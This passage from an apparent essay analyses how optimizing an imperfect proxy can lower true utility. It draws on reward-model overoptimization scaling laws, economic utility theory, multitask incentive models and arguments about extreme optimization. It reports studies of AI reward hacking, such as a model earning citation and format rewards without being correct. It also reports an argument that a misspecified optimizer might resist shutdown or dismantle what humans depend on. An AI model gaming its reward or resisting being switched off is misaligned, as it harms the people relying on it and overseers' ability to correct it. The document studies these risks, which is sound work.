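In the ten-unit example, this rule works very well from (2, 8), because it stops the machine just after the peak. From (8, 2), it stops the machine almost immediately, with a small loss. The rule prevents a long decline, but Neth accepts that it may never reach the best state or even improve on the starting point. Marklund and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion in their model with bounded reward, where limiting an AI system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

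The rule depends on people noticing the downturn in time, and Neth lists several reasons why they might not. True utility may depend on things they can't measure, the effects may come late, and a natural disaster or a hostile actor may be the real cause of a decline. Even a short delay can erase the gains. If people notice the downturn only after three more units have moved, a machine that started at (2, 8) stops at (8, 2), where true utility is back to its original 2.77. With a delay of four units, it stops at (9, 1), where true utility is 2.20. The rule also requires the machine to let people switch it off.

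An overall score can also hide the downturn. In robot-training experiments, *CriticHack* (2026) found that task success kept rising while one kind of failure became more common, so the success rate alone gave no reason to stop training.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, so developers need a principled limit on optimization. This argument doesn't refute Neth's rule, which doesn't require predicting that point. But it becomes a serious problem for the rule if, by the time the decline is visible, the damage is irreversible or the system can resist being switched off. Maier and colleagues worry most about this situation.

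### Measured curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found the same rise and fall in experiments on language models. Developers often train these models with a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons between answers to predict which answers they will prefer. Its score serves as the proxy. Human judgments were too expensive, so the experiments used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on the gold model's judgments. As they optimized against the smaller models' scores, the gold score first rose and then fell.

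They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. With d as its square root, two formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

- **Best-of-n sampling**, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score: d(α − βd).
- **Reinforcement learning**, which changes the model itself: d(α − β ln d).

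Here α reflects the early gains and β the later decline. In the formulas, the gold score returns to its starting level when d is twice its value at the peak for best-of-n sampling, and about 2.7 times its value at the peak for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Penalizing the KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

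The turn can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference data, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers. The turn can also occur without a learned proxy. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers rewarded a model separately for searching, citing sources, using the right format and being correct. Reward and accuracy rose together at first, then diverged at training step 1,302, because the model could earn the other rewards without being correct.

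More preference data postpones the turning point, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons increases that quantity by only about a quarter. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

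Optimizing some imperfect proxies never leads to a turning point. If a proxy overstates every answer's quality by the same amount, it still ranks the answers correctly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, one proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward, given the comparison data. Raising the average proxy score raises the average true reward by the same amount, so the gains can level off but can't reverse. A downturn occurs only if the proxy's errors get worse among the answers it scores highest.

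*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that for best-of-n sampling and some similar methods, a bounded true reward has at most one turning point as optimization increases, so it can only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper's method for finding the best stopping point needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, so it helps only where someone can measure the true reward.

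Recent experiments show several of these shapes. *MEND* (2026) trained an image generator on various learned measures of quality. When the generator was trained on PickScore, other measures improved and then mostly leveled off. When it was trained on a predictor of aesthetic ratings, the predicted rating rose from 5.2 to 9.7 while every other measure collapsed. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy dropped from 50% to 33% over its first three measured checkpoints while the proxy reward rose. Those accuracy figures come from only 84 examples, but a larger test after training also found a steep decline.

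Slowing gains are weaker evidence of a turning point than falling gains. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) uses human ratings to predict the gains from gentle optimization. Its formula is Ad + Bd², where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. When B is negative, it has the same shape as the best-of-n formula. Choi and colleagues warn against extending the curve to find a peak. A negative B means that gains are slowing, and they tested the formula only up to a KL divergence of 0.1. Even picking the better of two answers gives a KL divergence of 0.19 by the standard formula for best-of-n sampling.

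The experiments show that turning points occur, but not that the losses are unlimited. Gao and colleagues connect their results to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, and write that the β term results in an unbounded loss of utility "in the limit of optimization". This is true of their formulas, which are concave and eventually fall, so the proof above applies if d can grow forever. But d can't grow forever in a real language model. If answers have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, and the most a model can do to raise its proxy score is always give the answer that scores highest. This behavior is a finite distance from the original model's and has a finite gold score. Accuracy and win rates also can't fall below zero.

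The decline may also have a different cause. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher and keep doing so after extra length stops helping. This can happen without a shared budget that forces one attribute down as another goes up. The similar shape of the curves is therefore weak evidence that omitted attributes compete with the proxy for resources, and no evidence about how low those attributes can fall.

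## Utility that falls without limit as an attribute nears zero

Many attributes, such as food, can't fall below zero. When resources are fixed and an omitted attribute has a floor of zero, the loss can be unlimited only if utility itself falls without limit as the attribute approaches zero. Economists often assume the Inada condition at zero, which states that marginal utility grows without limit as an attribute approaches zero. This condition doesn't guarantee that utility falls without limit, because a utility function can become infinitely steep at zero and still have a finite value there.

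### The Inada conditions

The conditions come from growth theory. In its simplest model, an economy uses capital to produce output, consumes some of it and saves the rest as capital for the next period. Ken-Ichi Inada set out conditions on the production function in 1963. *Interior Optima and the Inada Conditions* (Aliprantis, Camera and Ruscitti, 2007) gives a version in which more capital always yields more output, but each unit adds less than the one before. The extra output per unit of capital is infinite at zero capital and falls towards zero as capital grows. Economists often impose the same conditions on utility.

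One benefit of the Inada conditions is that they guarantee a single positive level of capital per worker at which the economy settles, as Greiner explains in an encyclopedia entry, *Inada Conditions*. Capital per worker rises when it is below that level and falls when it is above it.

The conditions at zero also rule out corner solutions, which are choices that set something to its lowest possible level. Aliprantis and colleagues prove that a planner in this model always consumes some output and saves some. If the planner saved nothing, saving a small amount would be better because it would initially raise future utility at an unlimited rate and lower present utility at only a finite rate. The same reasoning rules out consuming nothing, since the first small amount of consumption would raise present utility at an unlimited rate.

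This argument is about a planner who maximizes true utility, so it doesn't rule out an attribute falling to zero when the objective omits it. It also doesn't establish how bad a corner is. Aliprantis and colleagues assume that utility is bounded and that consuming nothing has a utility of zero. If utility in each period is at most 1, and each period counts for 95% as much as the one before, lifetime utility always lies between 0 and 20, even for someone who never consumes anything.

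The square-root function behaves the same way. In the ten-unit example with U = √x + √y, suppose the proxy has driven y to zero. Restoring a hundredth of a unit of y adds 0.1 to utility, a rate of 10 per unit. Restoring a millionth of a unit adds 0.001, a rate of 1,000 per unit. The rate has no upper limit, but the higher rates apply to smaller amounts, and the total loss from omitting y is 1.31.

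The loss can even be trivial. If people care much less about y, so that U = √x + 0.05√y, the best choice still includes about 0.025 units of y. The Inada condition guarantees that omitting y is a mistake, but doing so lowers utility by only 0.004.

### Adding up marginal utility

The loss from reducing y from 1 unit to some smaller amount is the area under the marginal utility curve between those two points:

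u(1) − u(y) = ∫ u′(s) ds, taken from s = y to s = 1.

Utility is unbounded below exactly when this integral grows without limit as y approaches zero. The Inada condition concerns the height of the curve, while the loss depends on the area under it. Unlimited loss over a finite distance requires unlimited height, because a curve of limited height has a finite area over that distance. But unlimited height isn't enough, because a curve can be infinitely high at zero and still be narrow enough to have a finite area.

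One family of utility functions includes both cases:

u(y) = y^(1−h)/(1−h), with u(y) = ln y when h = 1.

Economists call this the constant-relative-risk-aversion family. A person with one of these functions would give up the same fraction of their wealth to avoid a gamble over, say, 10% of it, however rich they were. The higher h is, the larger that fraction. Marginal utility is y^(−h), so as y nears zero it grows without limit for every h above zero, but utility falls without limit only when h is 1 or more.

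The table shows the loss as y falls from 1 unit. Marginal utility at 1 unit is the same in every row.

| h | Loss when 0.01 is left | Loss when a millionth is left | Loss when nothing is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 13.8 | unlimited |
| 2 | 99 | 999,999 | unlimited |

Repeatedly halving y shows why h = 1 is the dividing line. Each halving lowers utility by 2^(h−1) times as much as the one before. With h = 0.5, each loss is 71% of the last, so the losses add up to a finite total. With h = 1, every halving lowers utility by the same 0.69, so the total loss grows without limit. The total also grows without limit with h = 2, where each loss is twice the last.

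In *Bounding the CRRA Utility Functions*, Suen (2009) proves a more general version using the elasticity of marginal utility, which is roughly the percentage by which marginal utility rises when the quantity falls by 1%. This elasticity is always h in the family above, but in general it can vary with the quantity. If the elasticity varies continuously and is positive at a quantity of zero, the Inada condition holds. If it is at least 1 throughout some range next to zero, utility is unbounded below. If it is less than 1 throughout such a range, including at zero, utility has a finite lower bound. The proof compares marginal utility with 1/y, the borderline case in which the area under the curve near zero is still infinite.

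Whether the loss is finite or unlimited can matter very little at quantities that a real system might leave. With h = 0.99, the loss can never exceed 100, while with the logarithm it has no limit. Yet when a millionth of a unit is left, the loss is 12.9 with h = 0.99 and 13.8 with the logarithm.

### Three functions in the ten-unit example

The next table applies three utility functions to the ten-unit example, with the whole budget spent.

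| y remaining | √x + √y | ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y) | ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.47 | 3.58 | 3.22 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 3.46 | 2.48 | −0.01 |
| 0.001 | 3.19 | 2.40 | −4.61 |
| 0 | 3.16 | 2.40 | minus infinity |

All three functions have diminishing marginal utility, and an even split is best for all of them. The first satisfies the Inada condition, but its loss is finite. The second doesn't satisfy it, because the marginal utility of y at zero is only 1. If y has a small enough weight in this function, it is best to have none of it. For example, if U = ln(1 + x) + 0.05 ln(1 + y), the best choice is x = 10 and y = 0, so a proxy that omits y does no harm.

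Adding 1 inside the logarithm changes utility a lot near zero but very little when y is large. At 100 units, ln y is 4.605 and ln(1 + y) is 4.615.

Economists who use functions like the one in the last column need some way to keep consumption away from zero. *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets* (2026) handles utility with a finite lower bound by adding a constant to make it non-negative. To extend its argument to utility that is unbounded below, it assumes that labor income never falls below some positive amount. People in the model can then always afford to consume something, and they choose to because their utility would otherwise fall without limit. A guaranteed income wouldn't protect them if a system spent it to maximize a proxy that omits consumption.

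### The same problem on another scale

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't apply directly to logarithmic utility, but measuring the attributes on a different scale turns some logarithmic problems into ones the theorem covers.

In the happiness and beauty example, the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and true utility is x + y. If we define X = 2ˣ and Y = 2ʸ, the budget becomes X + Y ≤ 20 and true utility becomes log₂X + log₂Y. Since log₂ is a fixed multiple of the natural logarithm, this is the ten-unit example with logarithmic utility, but with 20 units. Y approaches zero as y falls but always stays positive, so having no floor on y is the same as letting Y get as close to zero as we like.

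| Floor of y | Floor of Y | True utility after optimizing x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 0.03 | −0.68 |
| −100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | −95.68 |

Lowering the floor on y is therefore the same as lowering the smallest quantity Y can reach. In terms of Y, the theorem is that for any level of utility there is some positive quantity such that, if Y can fall below it, optimizing the proxy ends at that level or lower. Y = 0 itself is excluded because its logarithm is minus infinity, which is not a value y can take.

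The change of scale also changes the explanation for the turning point, from rising marginal cost with constant marginal utility to diminishing marginal utility with constant marginal cost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sensitivity avoids this ambiguity because it divides marginal utility by marginal cost, which cancels the change of units.

Whether the Inada condition holds also depends on the scale. The marginal utility of Y grows without limit as Y nears zero, but the marginal utility of y is always 1. Changing the scale relabels the states without changing how good they are, so it doesn't affect whether the loss is unlimited. If true utility were √X + √Y, it would become 2^(x/2) + 2^(y/2) on the original scale. Both attributes could then fall without limit, but true utility would never drop below zero.

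### A shopper with the wrong weights

Proxies often include an attribute but give it too little weight. With logarithmic utility, there is an exact formula for the resulting loss.

Suppose an AI system shops for a household with a fixed budget. The household's true utility is

c₁ ln x₁ + c₂ ln x₂ + … + cₖ ln xₖ,

where xⱼ is the amount of good j and cⱼ is its weight. An extra euro spent on good j adds cⱼ divided by the amount already spent on that good. At the best allocation, an extra euro adds the same utility whichever good it buys, so the household should divide its spending in proportion to the weights. A good with 30% of the total weight should get 30% of the budget, whatever its price.

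The system follows the same rule with its own estimates of the weights. Let pⱼ be the share of the budget that good j should get, qⱼ the share that it does get, and C the sum of the true weights. The household's loss is

C × [p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + … + pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ)].

The part in brackets is the KL divergence that Gao and colleagues used to measure optimization, applied here to spending shares. It is zero only when every share is right. Prices and the size of the budget don't affect the loss.

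In this example, the household has two goods, food and everything else, each with a true weight of 1. The last column shows the budget that would leave the household equally well off if spent in the right proportions.

| Share spent on food | Loss | Equivalent budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 1.02 | 60% |
| 1% | 3.23 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 5.52 | 6% |
| one millionth | 12.4 | 0.2% |
| nothing | unlimited | none |

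Omitting food is the limit of giving it less and less weight. The loss grows slowly as the weight shrinks, by about 2.3 for each tenfold cut in an already small weight. The rule also explains why a weight of one hundredth kept beauty from falling below about −2.3 in the happiness and beauty example. On the new scale, the machine spends 1/101 of its 20 units, or 0.198 units, on beauty, and log₂ of 0.198 is about −2.3.

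Giving one good far too much weight can cause more loss than giving it far too little. With ten equally valuable goods, underestimating one weight by a factor of 100 causes a loss of 3.6. Overestimating it by the same factor causes a loss of 19.3, because the other nine goods then share only 8% of the budget. A check for missing attributes would not detect this error, because the proxy still includes all ten goods.

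### Subsistence levels

People need more than a trace of food to live, so the collapse may come well above zero. The standard way to model this is the Stone–Geary utility function, which measures each good from a minimum level. In logarithmic form with two goods, it is

a ln(x − m) + b ln(y − n),

where m and n are the minimum levels and a and b are weights. As Sancho (2024) shows in *Stone–Geary meets CES*, a consumer with this utility function buys the minimum amount of every good and then divides the remaining money in fixed proportions.

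Suppose y has a minimum level of 2 in the ten-unit example, so that U = ln x + ln(y − 2). The best choice is x = 4 and y = 6, with a utility of 2.77. Utility is −0.24 when 2.1 units of y are left and −4.83 when 2.001 are left, and it falls without limit as y approaches 2. A machine that maximizes x can therefore cause an unlimited loss without using up y. A rule that kept y at 1 or above wouldn't prevent this, because it would still let y fall to 2.

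Estimates of minimum levels don't show that people are ruined below them. Using household spending in Spain in 2017, Sancho calculated minimum levels equal to 67% of actual spending on food, 30% on recreation and 22% on education. The method assumes that half of all spending goes on minimum levels, then divides that half between goods according to how strongly spending on each responds to income. When Sancho varied the assumed half from 43% to 56%, the minimum for recreation rose from 20% to 38% of spending. The poorest fifth of Spanish households divide their spending in about the same proportions as the calculated minimums, which supports the figures as a description of what poor households buy. But it isn't plausible that a family's utility collapses when it cuts its recreation spending to 30% of the average.

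The logarithmic version of utility is a sum, but Sancho also writes utility as a product, (x − m)ᵃ(y − n)ᵇ. At the minimum level, the product is zero and the logarithmic version is minus infinity. Both versions rank affordable bundles the same way and predict the same purchases, so we can't tell from purchases alone which is right.

Mitra and Sen (2023) raise a more basic objection in *A microeconomic analysis of subsistence*, which is that Stone–Geary functions implicitly assume everyone can afford the minimum. The functions don't define what people do if they can't afford it, presumably on the assumption that such people die at once. But undernourished people often live for years and keep making choices. Mitra and Sen cite a United Nations estimate that about 768 million people faced severe food insecurity in 2020. They also quote the economist George Stigler, who complained in 1950 of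 "some mystical references to the infinite utility of subsistence" in earlier work.

In their alternative, people below a threshold care only about food, and above it they also care about other goods, with preferences changing continuously at the threshold. For example, let y be units of food and x be units of other goods, and let utility be y when y is 2 or less and 2 + √(x(y − 2)) when y is more than 2. Food is essential here, since no amount of x can make up for having only one unit of food. But with ten units to divide between x and y, the best choice gives a utility of 6 and having no food gives zero, so the loss is finite. Someone can therefore accept the lesson of the Midas story, that gold can't replace food, without believing that starvation is infinitely bad.

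### What would count as evidence

Suen reports that studies of how people spread their consumption over time usually imply an h of 1 or more. If that held down to zero, utility would fall without limit. But these studies concern total consumption at ordinary levels, and Suen's main result shows why they can't settle what happens near zero. For any function in the family with h of 1 or more, Suen constructs another that matches it exactly above a chosen quantity, however small, but has a finite value at zero. The new function still satisfies the Inada condition.

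In the ten-unit example, a cruder version of this construction keeps ln y down to a thousandth of a unit and, below that, replaces it with a square-root curve that joins it at the same slope. Utility with no y is then −6.6 instead of minus infinity, and utility is unchanged for anyone with more than a thousandth of a unit. Suen considers such changes innocuous in most applications. They are innocuous in a growth model, because people never choose to go near zero. But a machine that maximizes a proxy without y drives y to zero, so the change turns an unlimited loss into a finite one.

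Useful evidence therefore has to come from people who have very little of the attribute. One way to learn about h is to ask how much of everything else they would give up to double what they have. Suppose everything else contributes ln x to utility. With h = 1, people would give up half of everything else, however small y is. With h = 0.5, they would give up 56% at y = 1, 8% at y = 0.01, and under 1% at y = 0.0001. With h = 2, they would give up 39% at y = 1 and almost everything at y = 0.01.

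These answers show how people rank outcomes, so they can show that an attribute is essential. To show that its loss is unlimited, we would also need to know which gambles people accept. Anyone who takes a small risk of losing the attribute completely for a modest gain can't regard that loss as infinitely bad.

### Food, liberty and variety

Food is the best candidate for something whose value behaves like a logarithm, at least over some range, because nothing else can replace it and a hungry person will give up a great deal for a little more. But a person dies once their food falls below a certain amount above zero, and taking away the rest does them no further harm, so a curve that keeps falling all the way to zero is wrong below that amount. When a system reduces the food supply of a whole population, the total harm grows with the number of people who go hungry or die. That total can be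 enormous, but it has a limit as long as the population is finite and no single death counts as infinitely bad.

Liberty is harder to judge because it has no natural unit. We can say what it means to halve a quantity of food, but halving someone's liberty could mean many things, and h changes with the scale we choose. How bad the worst state is doesn't depend on the scale. Many people would say that no amount of wealth could compensate them for losing all their liberty. If they mean it, liberty is essential to them, but this is a claim about ranking, as it was for food in Mitra and Sen's model. Prisoners in solitary confinement have very little liberty, yet hunger or pain can still make them worse off, which would be impossible if solitary confinement already had a utility of minus infinity. This suggests that even a nearly complete loss of liberty lowers utility by a finite amount, although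 it doesn't tell us how large that amount is.

Content diversity is the weakest candidate for utility that falls without limit. If we measure it in the recommender example by the number of kinds of content, it can't fall below 1 while the website shows anything. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so even logarithmic utility gives only a finite loss. Users can also leave a website that shows them the same thing every day, which limits how much it can harm them. That limit would be weaker if every website optimized a similar proxy, because users would have nowhere better to go.

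## Whether omitted attributes compete with the proxy for resources

A machine will deliberately reduce an omitted attribute only if doing so increases the proxy, however badly people need that attribute. In the ten-unit example it does, because every unit taken from y becomes a unit of x. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that something similar is true of every attribute at every level. The proof of Theorem 1 fails without this assumption, whatever the shape of people's utility.

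### What the swap requires

The swap in that proof works only if the machine can lower the omitted attribute without lowering anything in the proxy, and if doing so frees resources that can raise the proxy's value. Both conditions hold because the constraint function is strictly increasing.

The freed resource needs to improve only one of the proxy's attributes. Suppose the recommender website's staff can either sell advertising or moderate discussions, and engagement quality depends only on the ranking software. If the proxy includes both revenue and engagement quality, the machine will still move every moderator into sales to raise revenue, even though moderation doesn't compete with engagement quality.

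Optimizing the proxy gives no incentive to reduce an omitted attribute that competes only with other omitted attributes. Suppose x and y share staff time, y and z share floor space, and the proxy counts only x. The machine reduces y to zero to free staff time for x, but it leaves z alone because reducing z would not increase x.

Even very weak competition is enough to make a machine eliminate an omitted attribute. Suppose the budget is x + 0.001y ≤ 10, y can't exceed 10, and y starts at 7. A machine that maximizes x destroys all 7 units of y to raise x from 9.993 to 10. Theorem 1 applies to this case just as it does to the ten-unit example, but this case is much easier to fix. A machine that stopped within 0.01 of its maximum could leave y alone, and a proxy of x + 0.002y would raise y to 10 while lowering x by only 0.003 from its starting value.

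### Shared budgets, separate budgets and joint production

The table shows what happens when a machine maximizes x under three different relationships between x and y. In each case x can't exceed 10, and true utility is √x + √y.

| Relationship | Final x | Final y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget: x + y ≤ 10 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Separate budgets of 10 each, y starts at 7 | 10 | 7 if left alone | 5.81 |
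| Joint production: y = 2 + 0.5x | 10 | 7 | 5.81 |

With separate budgets, the machine gains nothing by reducing y or by maintaining it. If y is the condition of an unrepaired building that deteriorates by 10% a year, it falls from 7 units to 2.4 in ten years. People can prevent this by repairing the building themselves. Under a shared budget, repairs wouldn't help for long, because the machine would gain by taking whatever people restored.

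With joint production, pursuing the proxy attribute x also raises the omitted attribute y, from 2 to 7. Similarly, a beekeeper who cares only about honey also pollinates the neighbors' orchards. The machine can't make the proof's swap of less y for more x, because it has no way to lower y without lowering x. Maximizing the proxy also maximizes true utility here, which Neth notes sometimes happens.

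Joint production can also do harm. If x is a factory's output and y is clean air, the relationship might be y = 7 − 0.5x. Raising x from 0 to its maximum of 10 then lowers y from 7 to 2. The damage stops there because making the air dirtier doesn't itself increase output. Theorem 1 predicts that y would fall further, to its minimum.

### Rewarding one task out of two

Economists have studied the same question in people. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask how an employer should pay someone with several tasks when some are hard to measure. Their leading example is a teacher who teaches both basic skills, which tests can measure, and higher-order thinking, which they can't. Critics of test-based pay feared that it would draw teachers' effort away from higher-order thinking.

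Let t₁ be the effort a worker puts into the measured task and t₂ the effort put into the unmeasured one. The worker bears a personal cost C(t₁, t₂), which is separate from the constraint function in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance. The worker increases t₁ until its marginal cost equals α, and t₂ until its marginal cost is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so t₂ can be positive even though it earns no bonus.

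The effect of the bonus on t₂ depends on C₁₂, the amount by which an extra unit of effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. The tasks are substitutes if C₁₂ is positive and complements if it is negative. For example, let

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + kt₁t₂ − t₁ − t₂,

so that C₁₂ = k. The table gives the worker's choice of t₁ and t₂ for three sizes of bonus.

| Tasks | No bonus | Bonus of 0.5 | Bonus of 1 |
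|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (k = 0.5) | 0.67, 0.67 | 1.33, 0.33 | 2, 0 |
| Independent (k = 0) | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Complements (k = −0.5) | 2, 2 | 2.67, 2.33 | 3.33, 2.67 |

The bonus reduces unmeasured effort only in the top row. In the bottom row it increases unmeasured effort, as joint production did.

Holmstrom and Milgrom then work out which bonus is best for employer and worker together:

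α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on each task, C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast the marginal cost of each task rises, r is the worker's risk aversion, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The numerator is the gain from more measured effort minus the loss from the unmeasured effort it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus when the measurement is noisy, because workers dislike risky pay.

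In the example with k = 0.5 and no noise, the best bonus is B₁ − 0.5B₂. If the unmeasured task is worth twice as much to the employer as the measured one, the best bonus is zero, even though the employer values the measured task and can measure it perfectly. If it is worth more, the employer should penalize measured performance. If the tasks are complements, the best bonus is larger than B₁.

The extreme case is perfect substitutes, where the burden on the worker depends only on the total t₁ + t₂. A builder renovating a house can spend an hour on finishing by the agreed date, which the client can check, or on careful work, which the client can't. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, then leads the builder to spend no time on careful work. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without any careful work, a fixed wage is best, even for a builder who doesn't mind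 risk. On a fixed wage, the builder will still work for as long as the work is pleasant and doesn't mind how the time is divided, so the client can ask for some of each.

Employers can also reduce the competition between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The first job can then carry a strong bonus, because its holder has no unmeasured task to neglect. A textbook hosted by Saylor Academy adds that if the incentive for one task is too strong and the tasks are substitutes, the employer should strengthen the incentives for the other tasks. This works only if the employer can measure those tasks at least roughly.

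Some evidence suggests that firms behave as if tasks compete for effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, which sell through either their own staff or independent representatives. The best predictor of using their own staff was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. This fits their model, in which employees on fixed pay do better at work that is hard to measure, but it doesn't show how much effort a bonus would shift from one task to another.

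*Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) describes how Wells Fargo staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts earned about $2.6 million. The bank paid $185 million in penalties, and the damage to its reputation was far greater. The case is weaker evidence of competition for effort than it seems, because staff who opened fake accounts raised the measure without doing the measured task. Holmström treats this as a separate variant of the model.

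The case for a fixed wage doesn't carry over directly to AI systems, because it relies on people who like some of their work and will follow instructions when they have no stake in the outcome. A machine that only maximizes its proxy has no such motives. A closer equivalent of a weak bonus is weaker optimization. Cross and colleagues recommend studying quantilizers, which pick an action from the top few percent instead of always taking the best one.

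### The objection that good things go together

Some AI alignment researchers think that real attributes are more like complements than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model allows, because a machine chooses actions rather than setting the level of each attribute directly. A website might have a dozen settings that affect hundreds of things people care about, so a machine adjusting those settings can't produce most combinations of those things. Among the states that are easy to reach, the things people value tend to rise and fall together. The more of them the proxy includes, the harder it is to raise them all without also raising the ones it omits.

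If this is right, a machine of a given capability can safely optimize a proxy that is close enough to true utility. The safe margin of error shrinks as capability grows, but methods for learning what people value may improve at the same time, so the danger depends on whether capability or these methods improve faster. Marklund and colleagues similarly find that limited capabilities can avoid catastrophe. They also prove that a sufficiently capable machine causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward.

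A related objection is that the model's assumptions already contain its conclusion. If increasing any attribute always uses resources, there are always tradeoffs between attributes, and leaving one out of the objective is bound to hurt it. One NeurIPS reviewer made a similar complaint about the strict-increase assumptions.

The charge is largely fair as far as Theorem 1 goes, but the model does allow pure gains in efficiency, and some critics overstate the charge by denying this. A state that wastes resources lies inside the budget, and from there every attribute can rise at once. The model does rule out a final state like (10, 7) in the joint-production case, where x can go no higher and cutting y would free no resources.

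Cross and colleagues, whose proxies include every attribute, do not make this assumption. In the joint-production case, the Pareto frontier is the single state (10, 7), so every proxy that increases with both attributes is maximized there. They call a feasible set "sturdy" if no such proxy can cause even a partial catastrophe. They consider sturdy sets unnatural, as they do sets that allow a total catastrophe.

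### The reply that capable optimizers separate them

The usual reply is that two attributes increase together only until somebody finds a way to increase one without the other. Suppose a machine has 10 units of a resource, and y starts at 2. The machine's usual method turns one unit of resource into one unit of x, with half a unit of y as a by-product. A better method makes a unit of x from 0.8 units of resource, with no by-product. Another discovery lets the machine break down y and recover 0.2 units of resource from each unit of y.

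| What the machine can do | x | y | √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method only | 10 | 7 | 5.81 |
| Better method as well | 12.5 | 2 | 4.95 |
| Taking y apart as well | 13 | 0 | 3.61 |

The proxy is the same throughout, and x rises with each discovery. With only the first machine, x and y would be perfectly correlated across budgets of different sizes. If utility were logarithmic, the last discovery would make the loss unlimited, although it adds only half a unit of x.

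The same thing can happen to attributes that the proxy needs. Suppose a factory divides 10 units of resource between materials and its workers' health, and output is the product of the two amounts. Maximizing output gives 5 units to each, for an output of 25, so the workers' health is safe even if the proxy omits it. Robots that turn each unit of materials into 2 units of output don't change this, since they could produce only 20. But robots that turn each unit into 3 could produce 30, and the factory would then put all its resources into materials and none into health.

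In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state the general form of the reply as one premise in an argument they neither endorse nor reject. A machine with a badly specified goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can modify almost anything, or dismantle it for resources. Humans depend on their bodies and their environment, so extreme disruption would kill them. Everything people value would then compete with the proxy for the same matter and energy, even if it never did before.

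The premise holds only if taking something apart yields more resources than it uses. If dismantling a unit of y uses 1.2 units of resource and recovers 1, the machine leaves y alone. If a better technique reduces the amount used to 0.8, the machine dismantles all of y. Kovarik and colleagues also say that their hypothesis concerns the limit of extreme optimization and doesn't predict how much optimization would be needed.

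### What evidence would decide between them

Both sides expect the things people value to be correlated today, so finding such a correlation can't settle the dispute. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) measured the correlation between proxy and true reward in four simulated environments, using 30 runs of each system tested. The correlation was positive in three of the four, yet systems still pursued the proxy at the expense of the true reward. It was lower after training than early in training, which fits the reply, but it remained high. Repeated runs of one system mostly show how its results vary and reveal little about what happens when further optimization changes its behavior.

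*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this distinction to define reward hacking. A proxy is correlated if it tends to rise with true reward in the situations that arise under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The two can diverge completely in situations that the base policy rarely reaches. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, higher average speed went with shorter commutes when people drove normally, but a system that optimized average speed produced longer commutes than human drivers did.

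*Correlated Proxies* proposes penalizing the system for moving away from the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that the penalized objective gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward and keeps the system closer to the base policy when the correlation is weak. This in effect accommodates both the objection and the reply, since it relies on the correlation only near familiar behavior.

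A better test would hold the proxy fixed and vary the system's capability. Researchers could measure twenty things a service's users care about, build a proxy from five of them, and have increasingly capable systems optimize it. If the other fifteen kept rising, that would support the objection over the range tested. If they rose under weak systems and fell under strong ones, that would support the reply. Repeating the test with ten attributes in the proxy would show how much a more complete proxy delays the decline. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that developers need to validate a proxy under the selection pressure it will face.

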